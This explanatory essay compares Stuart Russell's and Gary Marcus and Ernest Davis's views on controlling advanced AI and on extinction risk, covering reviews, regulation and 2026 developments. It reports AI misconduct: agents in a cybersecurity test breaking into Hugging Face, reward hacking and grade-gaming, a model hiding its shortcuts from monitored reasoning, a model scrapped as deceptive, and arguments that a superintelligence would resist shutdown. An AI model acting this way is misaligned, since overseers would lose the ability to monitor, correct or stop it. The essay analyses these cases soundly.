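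Russell rejects the general idea that people could just switch a superintelligence off, though he does not mention Davis. He argues that it would already have thought of that and taken steps to prevent it. He likens the suggestion to saying that anyone can beat AlphaGo by putting stones on the right squares.

Russell doesn't describe those steps, and Davis's designers have the advantage of acting first. For a single robot that people understand well, Davis may be right. His device would be much less useful against a program that had copied itself to other computers. Someone also has to decide to use it, and a machine that understands people well enough might persuade them that nothing is wrong. Davis himself warns that a foolish or malicious person might build a superintelligence that controls its own switch.

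Dependence on AI systems would also make it difficult to switch them all off, even if every switch worked. Alexander notes in his *Book Review* that Russell imagines thousands of AI systems doing all sorts of work, from driving cars to managing social media. Alexander thinks keeping them all isolated would be as impractical as isolating electricity.

### What reviewers thought of the remedy

Alexander found Russell's proposal encouraging, partly because a machine would treat praise as evidence of whether it had helped, so it would gain nothing by forcing its owner to say "thank you" a million times. His main doubt was about the machine's prior. Suppose a machine concludes that someone values paperclips at 80 cents each, when she values them at 80 cents on weekends and 12 cents on weekdays. If the machine never considered that possibility, no amount of evidence will convince it, but if it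 considers every possibility, it learns only what she wanted at one moment. Russell acknowledges that no working system solves this.

Hanson, who thought Russell's warning premature, adds in his review, *Russell's Human Compatible*, that engineers have usually waited for a fairly concrete design before working out how to prevent particular failures. Future AI might, for example, consist of many small services, none with much influence over the world as a whole. He also defends robots loyal only to their owners, which Russell fears would steal or exploit loopholes on their owners' behalf. Hanson replies that if nearly everyone had such a robot, the robots would watch one another.

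In *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*, a review for *Physics Today*, Dihal (2020) praised Russell's book for its clear explanations and humor. But Dihal objected that too many people were writing about superintelligence and too few about existing problems such as algorithmic injustice. This objection doesn't address whether Russell's remedy would work, and some of those existing problems are cases of a misspecified objective.

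In *If We Succeed*, Russell lists several unsolved problems. People often act against their own preferences. A machine that assumed a chess player was rational might conclude from her losing moves that she wanted to lose. Preferences also change, which gives a machine a reason to steer them toward whatever is easiest to satisfy. Russell accuses social media algorithms of doing this, so adopting his principles would not automatically end it. A machine that serves many people must also weigh their interests against one another. Finally, nothing would stop a villain from building a machine without these safeguards.

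### Assistance games and language models

Researchers have made progress on assistance games, but mostly outside large language models, the deep-learning systems behind today's chatbots. *AssistanceZero* (2025) presents a method for solving more complex assistance games and tests it in the video game *Minecraft*, where an assistant that doesn't know the goal in advance helps someone build a structure. Assistants trained with this method did better than those trained with methods similar to the ones developers use on language models after initial training on text.

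The researchers left language models for future work but outlined a possible approach. Each chat message would count as a move in the game. One language model would play a person with a task that the assistant doesn't know, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it by the end of the conversation. If the judge rewarded the wrong things, the assistant would again be learning from a misspecified objective. No work published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have carried out this plan.

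Alexander raised a more basic difficulty in Astral Codex Ten, which is that training a deep-learning system to produce good results leaves no natural place to install uncertainty about what people want. Russell answered that this is a problem for deep learning in particular, and that future systems might combine deep learning with methods that people can program more directly. In *If We Succeed* he predicted that the field would probably move over the following decade toward systems built from explicit knowledge, logic and probability. Marcus and Davis wanted much the same change, in order to give machines common sense.

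## How have the two positions fared since 2019?

Since 2019 Marcus and Russell have come to want much the same regulation, but they still disagree about extinction. In March 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, both were guests on *The Trouble with AI* (2023), an episode of Sam Harris's podcast. According to a machine-made summary, Summify's *The Trouble with AI*, they discussed Go programs that lacked a deep grasp of the game, chatbots that could not generalize in arithmetic, and doubts that deep learning would lead to general AI. That last doubt appears in both books. The three also discussed Russell's idea of making machines uncertain about human values.

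By then Russell had defended his case against two of his critics, Pinker in the 2020 conversation and Mitchell in a 2021 debate. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021), he argued in the debate with Mitchell for a motion that ranked the pursuit of "true AI" among the gravest threats to humanity's survival.

### Letters and testimony

Later in March 2023 Marcus and Russell both signed an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. In May Russell also signed a one-sentence statement that said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Marcus did not sign it, and a few days later he told the news agency AFP that he wasn't "that concerned about extinction risk, at least for now", because the scenarios were not very concrete (Jammot, 2023,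 *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*).

Both men testified to the US Senate that year. Marcus appeared in May beside Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He asked for a safety review before any wide release, like the one for new drugs, and for an agency to monitor AI systems afterward. Russell, who testified in July, wanted a regulator too. He also proposed a compulsory off switch for any system that breaks into other computers or copies itself, a rule that Marcus and Davis's concerns would not have suggested.

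Marcus has continued to quote Russell on regulation. In *How Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and the Silicon Valley elite manipulate the public* (2024), an excerpt from his next book, *Taming Silicon Valley*, he repeats Russell's remark that sandwich shops and hairdressers face far more regulation than AI companies. He also accuses the companies of spreading a story of imminent doom. The story makes their products sound more powerful than they are, he writes, and draws attention away from misinformation, cybercrime and fake voices, for which the companies have no good solution.

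Marcus moved a long way toward Russell on whether people can control machines smarter than themselves. In 2019 he had expected people to stay in charge of such machines. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, later described future AI as something like a brilliant member of staff with no wish to dominate. Marcus replied that everyone wants to design AI that way, but that LeCun had offered "no guarantee that doing so is even possible." Russell had also asked in *Human Compatible* whether it was possible.

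### Marcus's three percent

In the field, "p(doom)" means a person's estimate of the probability that AI will destroy humanity or do comparable damage. In May 2025 Marcus debated his p(doom) with Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast about this danger. Doom Debates' *Gary Marcus vs. Liron Shapira* (2025) describes the dispute as whether the probability is about 50 percent or less than 1 percent.

In *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, Marcus recounts telling Shapira that a catastrophe was likely but that the death of every human being was extremely unlikely, because people are resourceful, genetically diverse and spread across the planet. He thought somebody might use AI to make a biological weapon at home and do great damage, but that others would eventually stop it.

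Two months later Marcus raised his estimate to "maybe 3%" because Elon Musk had alarmed him. Musk's company xAI had just released a new version of its chatbot, Grok. The chatbot produced antisemitic and violent material, and xAI seemed to Marcus to be correcting it by trial and error. Musk had also said that he'd like to be alive to see what advanced AI did even if it turned out badly. Marcus imagined a reckless person with worldwide influence giving a great deal of power to an AI system that nobody fully controlled and that was "not necessarily very smart". He had not changed his mind about machines' goals, and he still called the paperclip scenario contrived.

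This is the argument of *Rebooting AI* with much higher stakes. Marcus had said in 2019 that the issue was how much power a system had, and here he applied that to robots, drones and nuclear weapons. He still proposed much the same remedy, systems that can represent moral principles and reason about them, because he did not see how developers could make AI behave well through training data alone.

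Russell would consider Marcus's 3 percent intolerable. In December 2025 he told the journalist Whitworth, in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, that if people accept a yearly chance of one in ten million of a nuclear meltdown, the acceptable chance of extinction is at most one in 100 million. Marcus's figure is three million times that limit, and even if the risk were spread over a century, it would be about 30,000 times the limit each year. Someone who accepted Russell's limit would therefore want strict regulation whether Marcus or Shapira was right about the odds.

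### The argument in 2026

The subject reached a much larger audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a public warning. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports an online panic as millions of people learned that leading AI researchers debate the odds of extinction and estimate them at 10 percent, 20 percent or more.

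Marcus (2026) replied in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030* that nobody needed to worry about extinction by that date. He says machines are not trying to take over the world and will not be anytime soon. He accepts that superintelligence will "presumably" come eventually. But he argues that even a superintelligence with a motive to kill everyone would need a way to do it, and he has never seen a convincing explanation of how it would. He also thinks a decade of such warnings has made the leading AI companies richer, because each new alarm attracts investors.

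His demand for a concrete account is fair to people who predict that everyone will die within five years. It works less well against *Human Compatible*, where the central fear is that people will lose control of machines more capable than they are. That loss could be permanent and terrible even if most people survived.

Marcus was worried about the near future. A month later he warned on Fox Business that AI will kill people (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*). He considered self-regulation and the White House's safety frameworks insufficient.

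Russell became more worried. He told Whitworth that the danger felt "quite a lot closer" than it had four years earlier. He had signed an open letter that October calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until it could be done safely. In June 2026, according to the German report *KI-Experte Russell warnt vor Auslöschung der Menschheit* (2026), he said that humanity was losing control of the technology. But he does not regard disaster as certain. He told Whitworth that superintelligence could be made safe by a "long, narrow, difficult technology path" that the industry was not following.

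### Machines improved faster than either side expected

Marcus, Davis and Russell had all thought that deep learning would need major new ideas to get much closer to general AI. Russell told Pinker on the Future of Life Institute podcast that deep-learning systems do not really know things and could not, for example, read a book and use what they had learned to design a radio telescope. He expected progress to continue for perhaps another decade and then stall unless researchers brought back older ideas about knowledge and reasoning. At the end of 2025, he told Whitworth that chatbots might have reached "pretty much the plateau" because developers had used up the high-quality text.

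AI systems had not reached a plateau. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often they do the work at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5 percent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

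In the same month, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, with the company's AI model Claude. Understanding AI reported the result in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the organizations behind Lean and its mathematical library as having "full confidence" in the proof.

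Davis had set a much easier test in 2019, answering questions about a simple story or a film. Chatbots now routinely answer questions about stories, so by his own reasoning, his estimate of less than 1 percent for the risk from autonomous AI should rise.

### Marcus's reply

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), Marcus called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that people had misread it. He wrote that an exceptional mathematician had guided the work over several months and that current AI could not have done it alone. The proof also relied on Lean, which follows explicit logical rules, and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people had spent years writing. Medicine, business and robotics have nothing like this. Marcus compared the result to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov,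 which did not lead to much outside chess.

He is right that the checker matters. Few mathematicians can read the proof, but they trust it because Lean has verified it, whether or not Claude understands prime numbers. A doctor who asks a chatbot for a diagnosis has no such check. The division of labor between Claude and Lean also looks a little like what Marcus and Davis recommended, with a neural network working alongside explicit knowledge.

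The resemblance is limited, because *Rebooting AI* called for built-in concepts of time, space and causality, and Lean supplies none of those. Alpöge gives Claude more credit than Marcus does. He says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

Marcus also complained that the proof was 250,000 pages long and hardly elegant. Alpöge then admitted that the figure was a joke, and Landymore gives the real length as 60,000 pages. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that within a week Anthropic had used Claude to cut the Lean version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

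The comparison with Deep Blue is the weakest part of the reply. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude models also do paid freelance work, where no program can certify that the result is correct. The Remote Labor Index is therefore better evidence than the Riemann proof about how widely the progress applies. It also partly supports Marcus, because the best agent still falls short of a professional on nearly six projects in ten. The score doesn't measure whether a client could tell the bad work from the good without checking all of it.

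*Boom XOR Bust*, from the newsletter AGI Friday, notes that Marcus has steadily shifted to saying that human-level AI is at least a decade away, and calls it striking that this now counts as the skeptical position.

### Do the machines know what they don't know?

Capability and reliability have not improved together. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and, when a model fails to answer correctly, records whether it gave a wrong answer or admitted that it did not know. In the firm's October and November 2026 results, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gave a wrong answer in 59 percent of these cases and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 50 percent. The rates for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon were much lower, at 11 percent and 4 percent.

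These figures cover only the questions a model fails to answer correctly, so they are not overall error rates. A model that answers 80 questions out of 100 correctly and guesses on 59 percent of the rest gives about 12 wrong answers. A model that answers only 40 correctly and guesses on 4 percent of the rest gives two or three. A user can rely more on what the second model says, even though it answers half as many questions correctly.

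High rates of guessing support Marcus and Davis's warning that people would credit machines with more understanding than they have, since a wrong answer can sound as confident as a right one. The low rates are harder for them to explain, because they show that frequent guessing is not an unavoidable result of deep learning, which all four models use. However, a low rate doesn't prove that a model understands the world, since it may only have learned when to decline to answer.

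Guessing can also come from a misspecified objective. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess can only help. Training a model on such scores rewards guessing, however well the model understands the subject. The Artificial Analysis results do not measure how much of the difference between models comes from training and how much from understanding.

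### Shortcuts, scores and a scrapped model

The closest thing in today's models to the failure Russell predicted is reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training or testing without doing what the score was meant to measure.

Google describes a training mistake in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). Its developers meant to penalize a model for taking shortcuts in its tasks, but in one training run they mistakenly applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning, the notes it produces while working on a problem. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent. But the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent, which made its behavior harder to monitor even though its notes looked better.

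The accident supports Russell's claim that a flawed measure can produce results its designers did not want, even when they know exactly what they want. A better grasp of the world would not obviously have helped, since the fault was in what the developers penalized. But this was only one training run, and the numbers do not show that the model was trying to deceive anyone. Training may just have made some kinds of sentence less likely.

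A more serious incident came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in August that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. Agents capable of the break-in could probably also have worked out that nobody wanted it. If so, the case counts against Davis's view that a machine with enough understanding would be easy to keep from misbehaving. It counts less clearly against his claim that AI systems are "wildly unlikely" to pursue purposes of their own, because an interest in scores may well come from how people train and test them.

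In the fall OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra. According to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, tests had shown that the model was deceptive and misaligned in other ways. Russell commented, "I think it's about time." The episode gives some support to both sides of the argument about control, because the developers had produced a model they did not want but found out before they released it. A superintelligence, however, might be much better at passing such tests.

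The headline makes Russell sound more pessimistic than he was. InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the same interview, reports that he regrets introducing the term "value alignment" in 2014. People took it to mean that a machine must know exactly what they want before it can be safe, and he considers that unattainable. He took the same position in *Human Compatible*. He also criticized a proposal from Anthropic's leaders to slow AI development, and said governments should certify models before release, as they do passenger aircraft. Marcus and Davis had used aircraft parts to make a similar point in 2019.

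None of these incidents involved a machine built quite as the standard model describes. A route planner pursues an objective that its designers wrote into it. A language model first learns to predict text, and developers then train it by rewarding outputs that people or automatic graders rate highly. The reward changes how the model behaves, but the model doesn't necessarily adopt the reward as its goal. A badly designed reward might leave the model with a lasting tendency to seek high scores, a narrow bad habit or no noticeable fault.

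None of these machines was superintelligent either. Russell's most alarming prediction is that a capable machine will resist correction. Google tested something close to this by giving Gemini 4 Argon temptations to sabotage the systems that monitor it, and the model did not sabotage them. In rare cases during training, though, it did try to game its grading.
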